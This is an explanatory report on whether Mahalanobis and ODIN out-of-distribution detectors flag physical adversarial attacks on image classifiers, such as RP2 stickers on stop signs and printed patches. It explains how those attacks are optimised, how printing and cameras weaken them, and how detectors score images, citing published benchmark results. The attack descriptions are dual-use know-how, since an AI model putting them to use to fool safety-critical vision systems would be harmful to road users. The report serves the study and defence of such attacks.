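# Do out-of-distribution detectors catch physical adversarial attacks? The evidence on Mahalanobis and ODIN scores

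## How does a physical attack differ from a digital one, and what must a detector do?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the picture, or to the thing in it, that makes the classifier pick a wrong class. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs beside the classifier and gives every input a warning score, which should be high when the input does not resemble the classifier's training data. Researchers built these detectors for unfamiliar inputs, and some later showed that the same score also picks out images whose pixel values an attacker has altered in the file. Far fewer people have tested detectors on stickers and printed patches attached to real objects. The two detector families in this report are the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far the classifier's internal numbers lie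 from the averages of the known classes, and ODIN, which works from the classifier's confidence.

A traffic-sign classifier makes a convenient example. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built one called LISA-CNN for 17 common US road signs. It takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and passes it through three convolutional layers (banks of small filters that respond to local patterns) and a final layer that outputs 17 numbers, one per sign. The numbers at the inner layers are the image's features. The 17 numbers at the end are its logits, or raw class scores. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into positive values that sum to one:

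pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People read the largest value as the classifier's confidence. But the values sum to one whatever the input is, so a road-sign classifier also labels a photograph of a dog as some road sign, possibly with high confidence. OOD detectors exist to flag such inputs.

### Digital attacks

The standard definition of a digital attack includes a size limit. In *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), the attacker adds a change δ to an image x so that the classifier f gives a different answer, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), while keeping ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The subscript p specifies how size is measured. Under the maximum norm (p = ∞), ε is the most that any one pixel value may change. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept ε at 16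 or below, on a scale from 0 to 255, in its printing experiments because a viewer then sees a little noise at most.

Tests of detectors often use three digital attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the direction that raises the classifier's error for each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind and brings the image back within the ε limit after each one. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses an optimiser to search for the smallest change that produces the wrong class, with no fixed ε.

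A very small change to an image can be enough to fool a classifier. Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and an ε of 2 cut the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier by about half. But the attacker in that experiment could give the classifier an image file directly. A car takes its images from its own camera, so an attacker at the roadside can't control individual pixels.

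### Physical attacks

In *PADetBench*, a benchmark of attacks on object detection, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) distinguish digital attacks, which change the image after the camera has taken it, from physical attacks, which change the object beforehand. Most of the other differences follow from this. An attacker can put a sticker on a road sign but cannot alter the sky behind it, so the change is confined to one region. The camera's distance and angle, as well as the light, change continuously as a car approaches. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the camera's sensor may not register a very faint change, and that a printer cannot reproduce every colour an optimiser might choose.

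In return, the attacker is free from the size limit. A sticker may be black and white and plainly visible, as long as passers-by take it for graffiti. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) noted that many systems run without a person checking each input, so an attacker may not care about being subtle. A digital attack usually changes the whole image slightly, while a physical one usually changes a small part of it drastically.

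Two methods from 2017 set the pattern for physical attacks. Both are now old, but the main test of a Mahalanobis detector on physical attacks used stickers from one of them, robust physical perturbations (RP2).

RP2, the method of Eykholt and colleagues, searches for a single sticker pattern that works across many views of the same sign. It minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ) ]

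M is a mask, equal to one where stickers may go and zero elsewhere, and the first term discourages large changes inside it. NPS, the non-printability score, multiplies together the distances from each colour in the pattern to all the colours a printer can produce, so it is zero for a printable colour. The last term is an average over images xᵢ of the sign. J is low when the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen class y*, and Tᵢ shifts and turns the pattern to match the sign's pose in each image. The images include real photographs from various distances and angles, and synthetic variants with altered brightness or cropping. The researchers first ran the optimisation over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours sparse changes, to find where the classifier was weakest. They then placed a graffiti-shaped mask over those spots, optimised again, printed the result, cut it out and stuck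 it on the sign.

On a real stop sign, the stickers made LISA-CNN output "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle in a stationary test, and in 84.8% of the sampled frames from a moving car. For GTSRB-CNN, a second network trained mostly on German signs, the figures were 80% and 87.5%. A view counted as a success only if the classifier had read the clean sign correctly from the same position. The researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand. When they cropped semi-randomly instead, the success rate for the chosen class fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN was not always confident when fooled. Its top softmax value in the stationary sticker test ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, while GTSRB-CNN mostly gave the wrong speed limit a value well above 0.8.

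Brown and colleagues designed a single adversarial patch that an attacker can put into any scene, whatever objects it contains. Their optimiser pastes the patch into random images, at random positions, rotations and scales, and adjusts it to raise the average log-probability of a target class such as "toaster". They argue that the patch works because a classifier has to give each picture a single label, and the patch affects that label more than anything else in the picture. They measured success rates by inserting patches digitally into 400 test images for each patch size. Their evidence for the printed patch is a demonstration in which a network labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% once the sticker lay beside the fruit. They had not tuned the patch for printing, and on a third-party phone app it worked only when it filled a large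 part of the view.

Later designers kept most of these techniques. For example, the attack in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) includes a printability term and a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

### What the printer and the camera do to an attack

Kurakin and colleagues made the first systematic measurement. They printed clean and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and counted how many successful attacks no longer fooled the classifier. This share, which they call the destruction rate, was 12.5% for FGSM at ε = 16 and 90.3% for an iterative attack at ε = 4 that targets the least likely class. They suspect that iterative methods depend on fine adjustments between exact pixel values, which the camera destroys. Each setting used only about a hundred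 images, so the percentages are rough, but the ordering of the methods is fairly consistent.

Attacks made of small pixel changes can work in the physical world. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tested classifiers that read voting marks, changes of 16 on the 255 scale survived printing and scanning well enough to fool two of the classifiers badly. The statement in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) that such attacks cannot work physically is therefore too strong. The voting-mark experiments also show that results on digital files do not always carry over to paper, since two networks that were very easy to fool in the file were not especially easy to fool on paper.

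In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), moving the camera nearer or farther also severely disrupted most attacks. RP2 samples over distances to address this problem.

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) give the clearest recent comparison in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*. They attacked YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, two object detectors, which are networks that find objects in a scene and give each a confidence score, not systems for detecting attacks. The researchers optimised patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They tested each patch first in the image file and then as a print on the object, half a metre from the camera. Average confidence was 0.97 with no patch, 0.66 with the patch in the file and 0.90 with the printed patch, so printing removed more than three quarters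 of the effect. Results varied considerably between objects. YOLOv3's confidence in the cup fell from 0.97 to 0.24 with the patch in the file and 0.58 with the printed patch, but its confidence in the potted plant was slightly higher with the printed patch (0.87) than with none (0.81).

The researchers attribute the patches' loss of effectiveness in print to colour and noise. Even with an industrial printer, 99.34% of the pixels differed between a digital patch and the camera's view of its print, but 78.26% also differed between photographs of an unchanged laboratory scene taken 30 seconds apart. The largest single-pixel difference separates the two cases more clearly, averaging about 221 for the prints and 75 for the unchanged scene. The study is small (two attacks, one close distance, default software settings), and its purpose was to motivate a rival method that optimises the patch with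 a projector in the room. It shows that a patch can lose most of its effectiveness in print, but the RP2 results suggest that a patch designed for printing can lose much less.

Not every study finds a loss when an attack moves from simulation to the physical world. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.121 in simulation and an upper bound of 0.133 for the physical trial. These results are compatible with no gap, but the physical sample was too small to settle the question.

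### Changed files, pasted patches and photographed objects

Claims about "physical attacks" rest on three different kinds of image. In a changed file, the attacker has altered pixel values directly, usually across the whole image and within a limit on the size of the change. A pasted patch looks like a physical attack because it is conspicuous and confined to one region, but software inserts it into the file, and it is never printed or photographed. A photographed object has a real sticker or print on it when the camera takes the picture.

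Digitally pasted patches are popular because they are easy to apply and repeat, but they tend to overstate how well an attack would work in practice. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) treats its classifiers' accuracy under pasted stickers as a lower bound, because a real attacker would also have to cope with sloppy placement and camera noise. That argument holds for a classifier but does not carry over to a detector, because print and camera noise might make an attacked image look more suspicious, or might make clean photographs look suspicious too.

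Lian and colleagues observe that nobody can photograph a clean and an attacked object under exactly the same light and angle, so they use renderings from a driving simulator instead. These renderings have more realistic viewpoints and shadows than pasted patches, but unlike photographs of printed patches, they don't capture the effects of printing. Even current work doesn't always measure an attack in every setting. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, report that adding their patch to image files lowered average detection precision on one dataset to 28.3%, compared with 54.2% for a plain grey patch. For the simulated and printed versions, they show example pictures but give no rates.

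### What a detector has to flag

"Detection" also covers several tasks. One is flagging a new class, such as a dog shown to LISA-CNN. Another is flagging an attacked image of a known class, such as a stop sign with RP2 stickers. A third is flagging a wrong prediction, whatever caused it.

Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish new classes from attacks by the kind of shift involved. A new class is a semantic shift, since the picture shows something outside the known classes. An attacked stop sign is still a stop sign, so they classify the attack as a covariate shift, a change in appearance only. In their scheme, adversarial examples lie closer to the training data than any other shifted input because the change is imperceptible. Conspicuous stickers are easy to see, so they have no obvious place in this scheme. They might lie far enough from the training data for an OOD score to detect them,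 or they might resemble the dirt and graffiti on ordinary signs.

An image can also be both adversarial and out-of-distribution. Some attacks in *DARTS* (2018) start with a picture that isn't a traffic sign, such as a company logo, and alter it until the classifier labels it a traffic sign with high confidence.

A classifier can misread a clean image and correctly read an attacked one. LISA-CNN has 91% accuracy on its test set, so it misreads about nine clean images in a hundred. Kurakin and colleagues call every image their methods produce "adversarial", including those the classifier still gets right. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, the main direct test of a Mahalanobis detector on stickers, likewise label a frame by whether the sign carries stickers. LISA-CNN still read 22.3% of their frames of stickered yield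 signs correctly. A detector that lets one of those frames pass has missed an attack, even though the classifier read the sign correctly.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector outputs a score, and its user picks a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of attacked images that raise the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that do. Kaur and colleagues give a worked case for VisionGuard, a detector that compares the softmax output before and after a harmless change to the image, here in brightness. On a set of photographed signs, a threshold of 0.43 gave a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 19%. For 100 attacked and 100 clean images, that means:

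| | Attacked images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 19 |
| No alarm | 20 | 81 |

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two success rates, (80% + 81%) / 2 = 80.5%. Testing on equal numbers of attacked and clean images makes the detector look more useful than it would be on a road. If one sign in a thousand carried stickers, the same threshold would produce about 190 false alarms and, on average, less than one true alarm per thousand signs.

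Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots this tradeoff, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so chance is 50%. VisionGuard reached 89.43% on those photographs. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If a new camera raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but a detector with a threshold fixed beforehand would flag more clean signs.

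## How do the Mahalanobis detector and ODIN score an image, and what were they first tested on?

Both detectors run on an already trained classifier without changing its weights. ODIN was introduced in 2017. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed the Mahalanobis detector for both unfamiliar images and digital attacks, which makes it the more natural candidate for catching adversarial stickers.

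### The distance to the nearest class

If a layer outputs d numbers for each image, each image is a point in d-dimensional space. Images of one class should form a cloud around a centre, and an abnormal image should land outside all the clouds. Lee and colleagues assume that each cloud follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with its own centre but the same shape as the others.

Fitting the clouds needs only the classifier's training images. Write f(x) for the features of image x. The centre of class c is the mean over its N_c training images:

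μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ f(xᵢ), summing over the images of class c

The shared shape is a covariance matrix V, which pools the deviations of all N training images from their own class means:

V = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − μ_cᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − μ_cᵢ)ᵀ, where cᵢ is the class of image i

The diagonal of V holds the variance of each feature within a class, and the other entries record how features vary together. The detector then takes the squared Mahalanobis distance from a new image to the nearest class:

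d²(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Lee and colleagues negate the Mahalanobis distance and call the result a confidence score, so a high value means the image looks normal. Without the minus sign, it is a warning score, and a high value means the image looks abnormal.

Multiplying by V⁻¹ divides a shift in any direction by the variance in that direction. Take a layer with two uncorrelated features, a class mean of (0, 0), and variances of 4 and 0.25. An image whose features have shifted to (3, 0) gets a squared distance of 3²/4 = 2.25. An image at (0, 1.5) gets 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The first image has moved twice as far in ordinary distance but is much less unusual for the class, because the first feature varies a lot among the class's normal images. If the class's features are Gaussian, about a third of its own images lie farther out than the first point, and about one in a hundred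 farther out than the second.

So an attack can change the features a lot and still get a low score if it moves them in a direction in which clean images already vary. It can also get a low score by moving them close to the mean of another class, because the detector measures the distance to the nearest class mean, whether or not that class is the right one. Suppose a second class has its mean at (4, 0). The squared distance from the image at (3, 0) to that mean is only (3 − 4)²/4 = 0.25, so the image scores like an ordinary member of the wrong class.

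The same two classes show why Lee and colleagues prefer features to softmax values. If both classes are Gaussian, equally common and equal in shape, the probability of each class is a softmax over −d²/2. A point at (40, 0) has a squared distance of 400 from the first class and 324 from the second. The softmax probability of the second class is therefore e³⁸ times that of the first, or almost exactly 1, although the point is far from both classes. Softmax depends only on the difference between the squared distances, whereas the Mahalanobis score uses the smallest distance itself.

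Lee and colleagues also use this link between Gaussian clouds and softmax to argue for the Gaussian assumption. Gaussian clouds of equal shape imply a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can have features of any shape, so they write only that the features "might" be Gaussian. Their experimental support is indirect. Assigning each test image to its nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the network's own softmax layer, and a two-dimensional plot of the features of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, showed ten separate clusters. These results are good evidence that the class means are in sensible places, but weak evidence about the outer edges of the clouds, where a detector has to set its threshold. Kaur and colleagues suspect that the assumption fails for some physical attacks.

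### The input step and the sum over layers

Lee and colleagues add two refinements to the basic distance. The first is a small change to the image before the final measurement:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ d²(x))

The gradient ∇ₓ d² measures how the distance changes with each pixel, and the step moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction brings the features closer to the nearest class mean. The calculation is almost the same as in FGSM, the one-step digital attack, but it has the opposite purpose of making the image look more normal. The step helps if familiar images respond to it more strongly than unfamiliar ones, because this widens the gap between their scores. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ODIN already had a similar step, which raises the softmax value of the predicted class, whereas theirs raises the Mahalanobis confidence.

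The second refinement is to measure the distance at several depths of the network, using the features at the end of each block of neighbouring layers. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of numbers for each of its filters, with one number per image region. The detector averages each grid into a single number to save computation, which discards the information about where in the image the filter responded. In tests with a network trained on CIFAR-10, scores from early layers often separated abnormal images better than scores from the final features did.

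Every layer ℓ has its own class means and its own covariance. For each one, the detector finds the nearest class, alters the original image with that layer's gradient, runs the altered image through the network and measures the distance to the nearest class again. With M_ℓ for the resulting confidence (minus the squared distance), the final score is a weighted sum:

M = Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ

### Which data set the weights and the threshold

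The class means and covariances come from clean training images, but Lee and colleagues fit the weights α_ℓ with logistic regression, a standard method that finds the weights that best separate two labelled groups. One group must be abnormal images, so the full detector is fitted using examples of what it is supposed to catch.

For the tests on unfamiliar images, Lee and colleagues fitted the detector on a separate validation set of 1,000 images from each pairing of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. For the tests on attacks, they fitted it on clean, attacked and randomly noised versions of a random 10% of the test images and evaluated it on the other 90%. They used the same fitting data to choose the size of the input step from eleven values between 0 and 0.2. Because a user may not have unfamiliar images to fit on, they also tried fitting it only on clean images and FGSM-attacked copies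 of them.

A layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero, so it has little effect on the sum. But the weights reflect only how useful each layer is on the abnormal images used to fit them.

A detector in use also needs a fixed threshold. Lee and colleagues mostly avoid choosing one by reporting AUROC, which covers all thresholds, and otherwise set it so that 95% of clean images pass. Kaur and colleagues chose theirs from the detector's results on AdvNet, a dataset of photographed traffic signs with and without stickers, so their threshold takes physical attacks into account, which nothing in the 2018 paper does.

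### How ODIN scores an image

ODIN stays at the output end of the network. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, start from an earlier detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which simply treats an image as unfamiliar if its largest softmax value is low. They change the softmax by dividing all logits by a temperature T:

pᵢ(x; T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

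T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. ODIN typically uses T = 1000, which makes the values almost equal. It may seem odd to improve a confidence score by flattening it so thoroughly, but a short calculation shows what remains. For a small number a, exp(a) is about 1 + a. With N classes, a top logit z_max and a mean logit z̄, the largest softmax value at a high temperature is therefore approximately

1/N + (z_max − z̄)/(N·T)

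N and T are the same for every image, so the ranking of images depends only on the gap between each image's top logit and its mean logit. The table shows this calculation for 17 classes, the number in the road-sign network LISA-CNN.

| Top logit | Other 16 logits | Largest softmax value, T = 1 | Largest softmax value, T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all 0 | 0.9027 | 0.0591 |
| 12 | all 0 | 0.9999 | 0.0595 |
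| 20 | all 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0599 |
| 12 | one at 11, the rest 0 | 0.7310 | 0.0595 |

All the values in the last column are just above 1/17, or 0.0588. The differences look negligible, but a threshold depends only on the order of the scores. At T = 1, raising the top logit from 12 to 20 barely changes the score, since both values are already close to 1. At T = 1000, the same step changes the score slightly more than the step from 5 to 12, as expected for a gap of 8 rather than 7. The last row shows the drawback of a high temperature. When two classes nearly tie, ordinary softmax drops to 0.73, but ODIN's score barely changes because it measures how far the top logit is above the average one, which is still a lot. The score is therefore nearly insensitive to a single close rival.

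Liang and colleagues explain the benefit of a high temperature with the next term of the approximation, which involves the squared gaps between the top logit and the others and lowers the score. In their data, familiar images had larger average gaps than unfamiliar ones, which helps the detector. But among images with the same average gap, the familiar ones had larger squared gaps, which hurts it. The squared term shrinks faster than the first as T grows, so a high temperature removes the harmful part. Their results barely changed above about T = 100, and they prove that, without the input step, the error approaches a constant as T goes to infinity. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the effect as turning the softmax score back into logits. It also distinguishes ODIN from confidence calibration, which uses a much milder temperature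 to make a network's confidence match its accuracy.

Next comes the input step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T))

ODIN moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the top softmax value, p_max. To a first approximation, log p_max rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so an image's score rises more if the network's confidence responds strongly to small pixel changes. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones with the same score, so the step helps separate the two groups' scores. Too large an ε makes detection worse, probably because the approximation no longer holds.

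ODIN runs the altered image through the network, takes the largest softmax value at temperature T, and calls the image unfamiliar if that value is at or below a threshold δ. The classifier still uses the original image for its prediction.

ODIN has no layer weights to fit, but T, ε and δ are also tuned on unfamiliar images. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset, tried ten values of T and 21 values of ε between 0 and 0.004, and kept the pair that wrongly accepted the fewest of these images while accepting 95% of familiar images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives a different ε for every unfamiliar dataset, and modifies the search so that it needs no unfamiliar data.

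Liang and colleagues tested how much the choice of tuning set matters by tuning ODIN on one dataset and evaluating it on another. For one network, ODIN missed 7.5% of shrunken photographs from TinyImageNet, a 200-class image collection, with six of the seven tuning sets. Tuning on the seventh, a set of cropped scenes, led to ε = 0, which switches off the input step, and ODIN then missed 14.9%. So ODIN is fairly tolerant of the choice of tuning set as long as the set contains unfamiliar photographs or plain noise. It did worse when Lee and colleagues later tuned it on FGSM attacks.

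### The original tests on unfamiliar images

Both papers count familiar images as positives, so a "true positive rate" of 95% in their tables means that 5% of clean images raise a false alarm.

Liang and colleagues trained a 100-layer DenseNet and a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For out-of-distribution images, they used five sets of photographs and two sets of random noise. The photographs came from TinyImageNet and two collections of scenes, LSUN and iSUN, and were cropped or shrunk to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the range of AUROC over the five sets of photographs.

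| Network and training data | Largest softmax value | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.1–95.4% | 98.2–99.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 69.9–83.7% | 90.1–97.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.0–94.5% | 92.1–95.9% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 72.2–82.0% | 84.0–92.0% |

ODIN beat the plain softmax value in every comparison, and its AUROC on noise was at least 98.5%. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar images. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, ODIN missed only 3.8% to 8.7% of the unfamiliar photographs on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, but 39.6% to 57.3% on the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

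ODIN did much worse when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data. Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 at random into 80 classes for training and 20 for testing. With a DenseNet, ODIN's AUROC on the 20 held-out classes was 77.8%, hardly better than the 76.6% of the plain softmax value, and it missed 81.1% of the held-out images at 5% false alarms. In one example, the network's outputs for a red pepper looked much like those for an apple, one of its training classes. A stop sign with stickers on it still looks mostly like a stop sign, so on resemblance alone, one would expect it to behave more like the red pepper than like a photograph of a bedroom, though an attacker has also chosen the stickers to affect the network strongly.

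Some of ODIN's false alarms are useful because, even on familiar data, the classifier is more likely to be wrong about images with low scores. With the threshold set so that 80% of the clean images passed, the DenseNet classified up to 98.5% of the passed images correctly but only about 82% of the rejected ones.

None of these tests included an attack. Liang and colleagues proposed ODIN to detect unfamiliar data, and later papers tested it on attacked images.

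Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison a year later. They trained a DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number digits, and tested each network on three sets of unfamiliar images. With weights fitted on images from the dataset in question, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was between 97.2% and 99.9% in all 18 pairings. ODIN's ranged from 85.2% to 99.2%. For one pairing, a ResNet that knew CIFAR-10 and had to flag SVHN digits, they added the refinements one at a time:

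| Score | AUROC | Digits flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 89.88% | 32.47% |
| ODIN | 96.65% | 86.55% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 93.92% | 54.51% |
| Mahalanobis with input step | 98.30% | 92.26% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 98.37% | 91.45% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 99.14% | 96.42% |

The distance to the nearest class alone performs worse than ODIN here. The Mahalanobis detector does better than ODIN when it adds either an input step similar to ODIN's or a weighted sum over layers, which requires examples of abnormal images.

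The Mahalanobis detector lost little in most pairings when it was fitted on FGSM attacks instead of unfamiliar images, but it lost a lot with the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. There, AUROC fell from 98.4% to 84.4% on SVHN digits and from 98.2% to 82.3% on LSUN scenes. ODIN tuned the same way fell further on SVHN, from 93.9% to 72.0%, which is below the plain softmax value's 79.5%. Lee and colleagues remark that their detector fitted on FGSM still outperforms ODIN tuned on unfamiliar images, but by AUROC this doesn't hold in four of the 18 pairings in their table, including both CIFAR-100 ResNet pairings above. FGSM attacks are evidently a poor substitute for unfamiliar photographs in some networks, and these results don't show whether they are a better substitute for adversarial stickers.

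The familiar test images in these tests came from the same collections as the training images, with no change in weather, lighting or camera. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage by applying 15 kinds of heavy corruption, such as noise and blur, to both familiar and unfamiliar images. They class the Mahalanobis detector among those that rely on statistics of the training data. In their ImageNet tests, detectors of this type dropped to an AUROC of around 50%, which is chance.

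### The original tests on digital attacks

Lee and colleagues attacked the same six networks with FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack, the basic iterative method (BIM) and DeepFool. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, much as PGD does, and DeepFool uses geometric formulas to find a nearby image that the network classifies differently. The table gives the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC in percent. Where there are two figures, the first is for weights fitted on the same attack and the second is for weights fitted on FGSM only.

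| Network and training data | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.94 | 99.78 / 99.51 | 83.41 / 83.42 | 87.31 / 87.95 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.86 | 99.17 / 98.27 | 77.57 / 75.63 | 87.05 / 86.20 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 99.85 | 99.28 / 99.12 | 95.10 / 93.47 | 97.03 / 96.95 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.94 | 99.57 / 98.91 | 91.57 / 78.06 | 95.84 / 93.90 |
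| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.77 | 96.90 / 96.38 | 85.26 / 81.95 | 91.77 / 90.96 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 99.62 | 97.15 / 95.39 | 95.73 / 72.20 | 92.15 / 86.73 |

Detection was nearly perfect on FGSM, the weakest of the four attacks. The DenseNet trained on SVHN still classified 56% of the FGSM-attacked digits correctly, compared with less than 1% under each of the other three attacks. Detection was good but clearly imperfect on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images, which fool the networks far more reliably.

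The detector fitted on FGSM generally worked well on other attacks. In 16 of the 18 comparisons, it lost less than six points of AUROC. Both exceptions are DeepFool attacks on a ResNet, where it lost about 14 and 24 points. This is the best evidence in the paper that the detector can catch an attack it was not fitted on. But all four attacks make small changes spread across an image file, so the test covers only attacks similar to FGSM.

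One rival detector in the comparison failed badly when tested on an attack it was not fitted on. It combines the largest softmax value with an estimate of how densely clean images surround the input. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for BIM images was 96.80% when fitted on BIM but 3.10% when fitted on FGSM. An AUROC that far below 50% means the detector ranked nearly every attacked image as more normal than the clean ones. The Mahalanobis detector never failed this way, although the rival beat it on DeepFool images for the ResNet trained on SVHN, with 84.30% against 72.20%.

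With weights fitted on FGSM, DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect on all six networks, even though it made the largest changes to single input values. Lee and colleagues report the largest change to any single input value, averaged over images. DeepFool had the highest average on every network, between 0.25 and 0.62, compared with 0.21 to 0.26 for FGSM and BIM and 0.03 to 0.15 for Carlini-Wagner. One likely reason DeepFool was harder to detect is that FGSM moves every pixel by the full amount, while DeepFool keeps the total change small and lets individual pixels move farther. Drastically changing some pixels, as stickers also do, therefore did not guarantee a high score.

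Every attack in these tests targeted only the classifier, without also trying to keep the Mahalanobis score low. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, list the Mahalanobis detector among those that have no guarantees and that attackers who know about them routinely bypass. Lee and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis detector with ODIN only on unfamiliar images, so their paper, which extended OOD detection to attacks, gives no figure for ODIN on any attack.

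## What happened when a Mahalanobis detector was tested on stickered traffic signs?

Kaur and colleagues filmed road signs with a phone, some clean and some with RP2 stickers on them. They wanted to improve VisionGuard (VG), a detector from the same group, by combining its results over several video frames. For comparison, they also tested the Mahalanobis detector (MD) and an entropy-based detector (ED) that other researchers had designed for digital attacks. ED groups an image's pixel values into fewer levels, smooths the result if the values still vary widely, and flags the image if the classifier then assigns it a different class. Kaur and colleagues describe the comparison as the first evaluation of MD and ED against robust physical attacks.

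The classifiers were LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, which RP2's inventors had attacked in 2017. GTSRB-CNN has 43 classes and 95.7% accuracy on its own test set. Kaur and colleagues chose the detectors' settings on AdvNet, an existing collection of photographs, and then measured accuracy on the new videos.

### The photographs behind the thresholds

Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems*, introduced VG and made the AdvNet dataset to test it. They photographed stop, yield and Speed Limit 35 signs with a 12-megapixel phone, varying the light, angle, distance and background. AdvNet has 2,645 images of clean signs and 4,007 of stickered ones, all 32 by 32 pixels, the input size for both LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. The researchers ran the RP2 code on an image of the sign and used the output to guide where they placed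 black and white stickers on the real one. They prepared stickers against LISA-CNN for all three signs, but against GTSRB-CNN only for the stop sign, because they had no German signs to photograph.

As targeted attacks, the stickers often failed:

| Network and sign | Intended class | Stickered images given the intended class | Stickered images still read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN, stop | Speed Limit 35 | 3.7% | 36.03% |
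| LISA-CNN, yield | Speed Limit 35 | 48.18% | 40.41% |
| LISA-CNN, Speed Limit 35 | Turn right | 48.55% | 18.51% |
| GTSRB-CNN, stop | Speed Limit 35 | 0% | 21.33% |

Many of the other images were misclassified as something the attack had not targeted. LISA-CNN classified 36.76% of the stickered stop signs as Speed Limit 55, and GTSRB-CNN classified 44.71% of those it was tested on as pedestrian crossings.

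Eykholt and colleagues had made the same two networks predict their chosen class in 80% to 100% of stationary tests. Kantaros and colleagues suspect that the background matters, and they noticed that small changes in a sticker's size or position altered the result. Position is hard to copy exactly, and *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* notes that the code RP2 uses to find sticker locations is not public. The targets may also have differed, since the published stickers for LISA-CNN were aimed at Speed Limit 45 and Kantaros and colleagues wanted 35. Hit rates have also been disappointing outside AdvNet. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark that renders patches realistically onto more than 14,000 photographed signs, concludes that patch attacks may be less of a threat than people believed.

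The University of Pennsylvania page for AdvNet describes the stickered images as able to fool state-of-the-art networks. LISA-CNN misread 68.38% of them, but it also misread 17.28% of the clean images. A detector that flagged exactly the images LISA-CNN misread would therefore have a balanced accuracy of only 76% when scored on whether each sign has stickers, despite perfectly identifying the network's errors.

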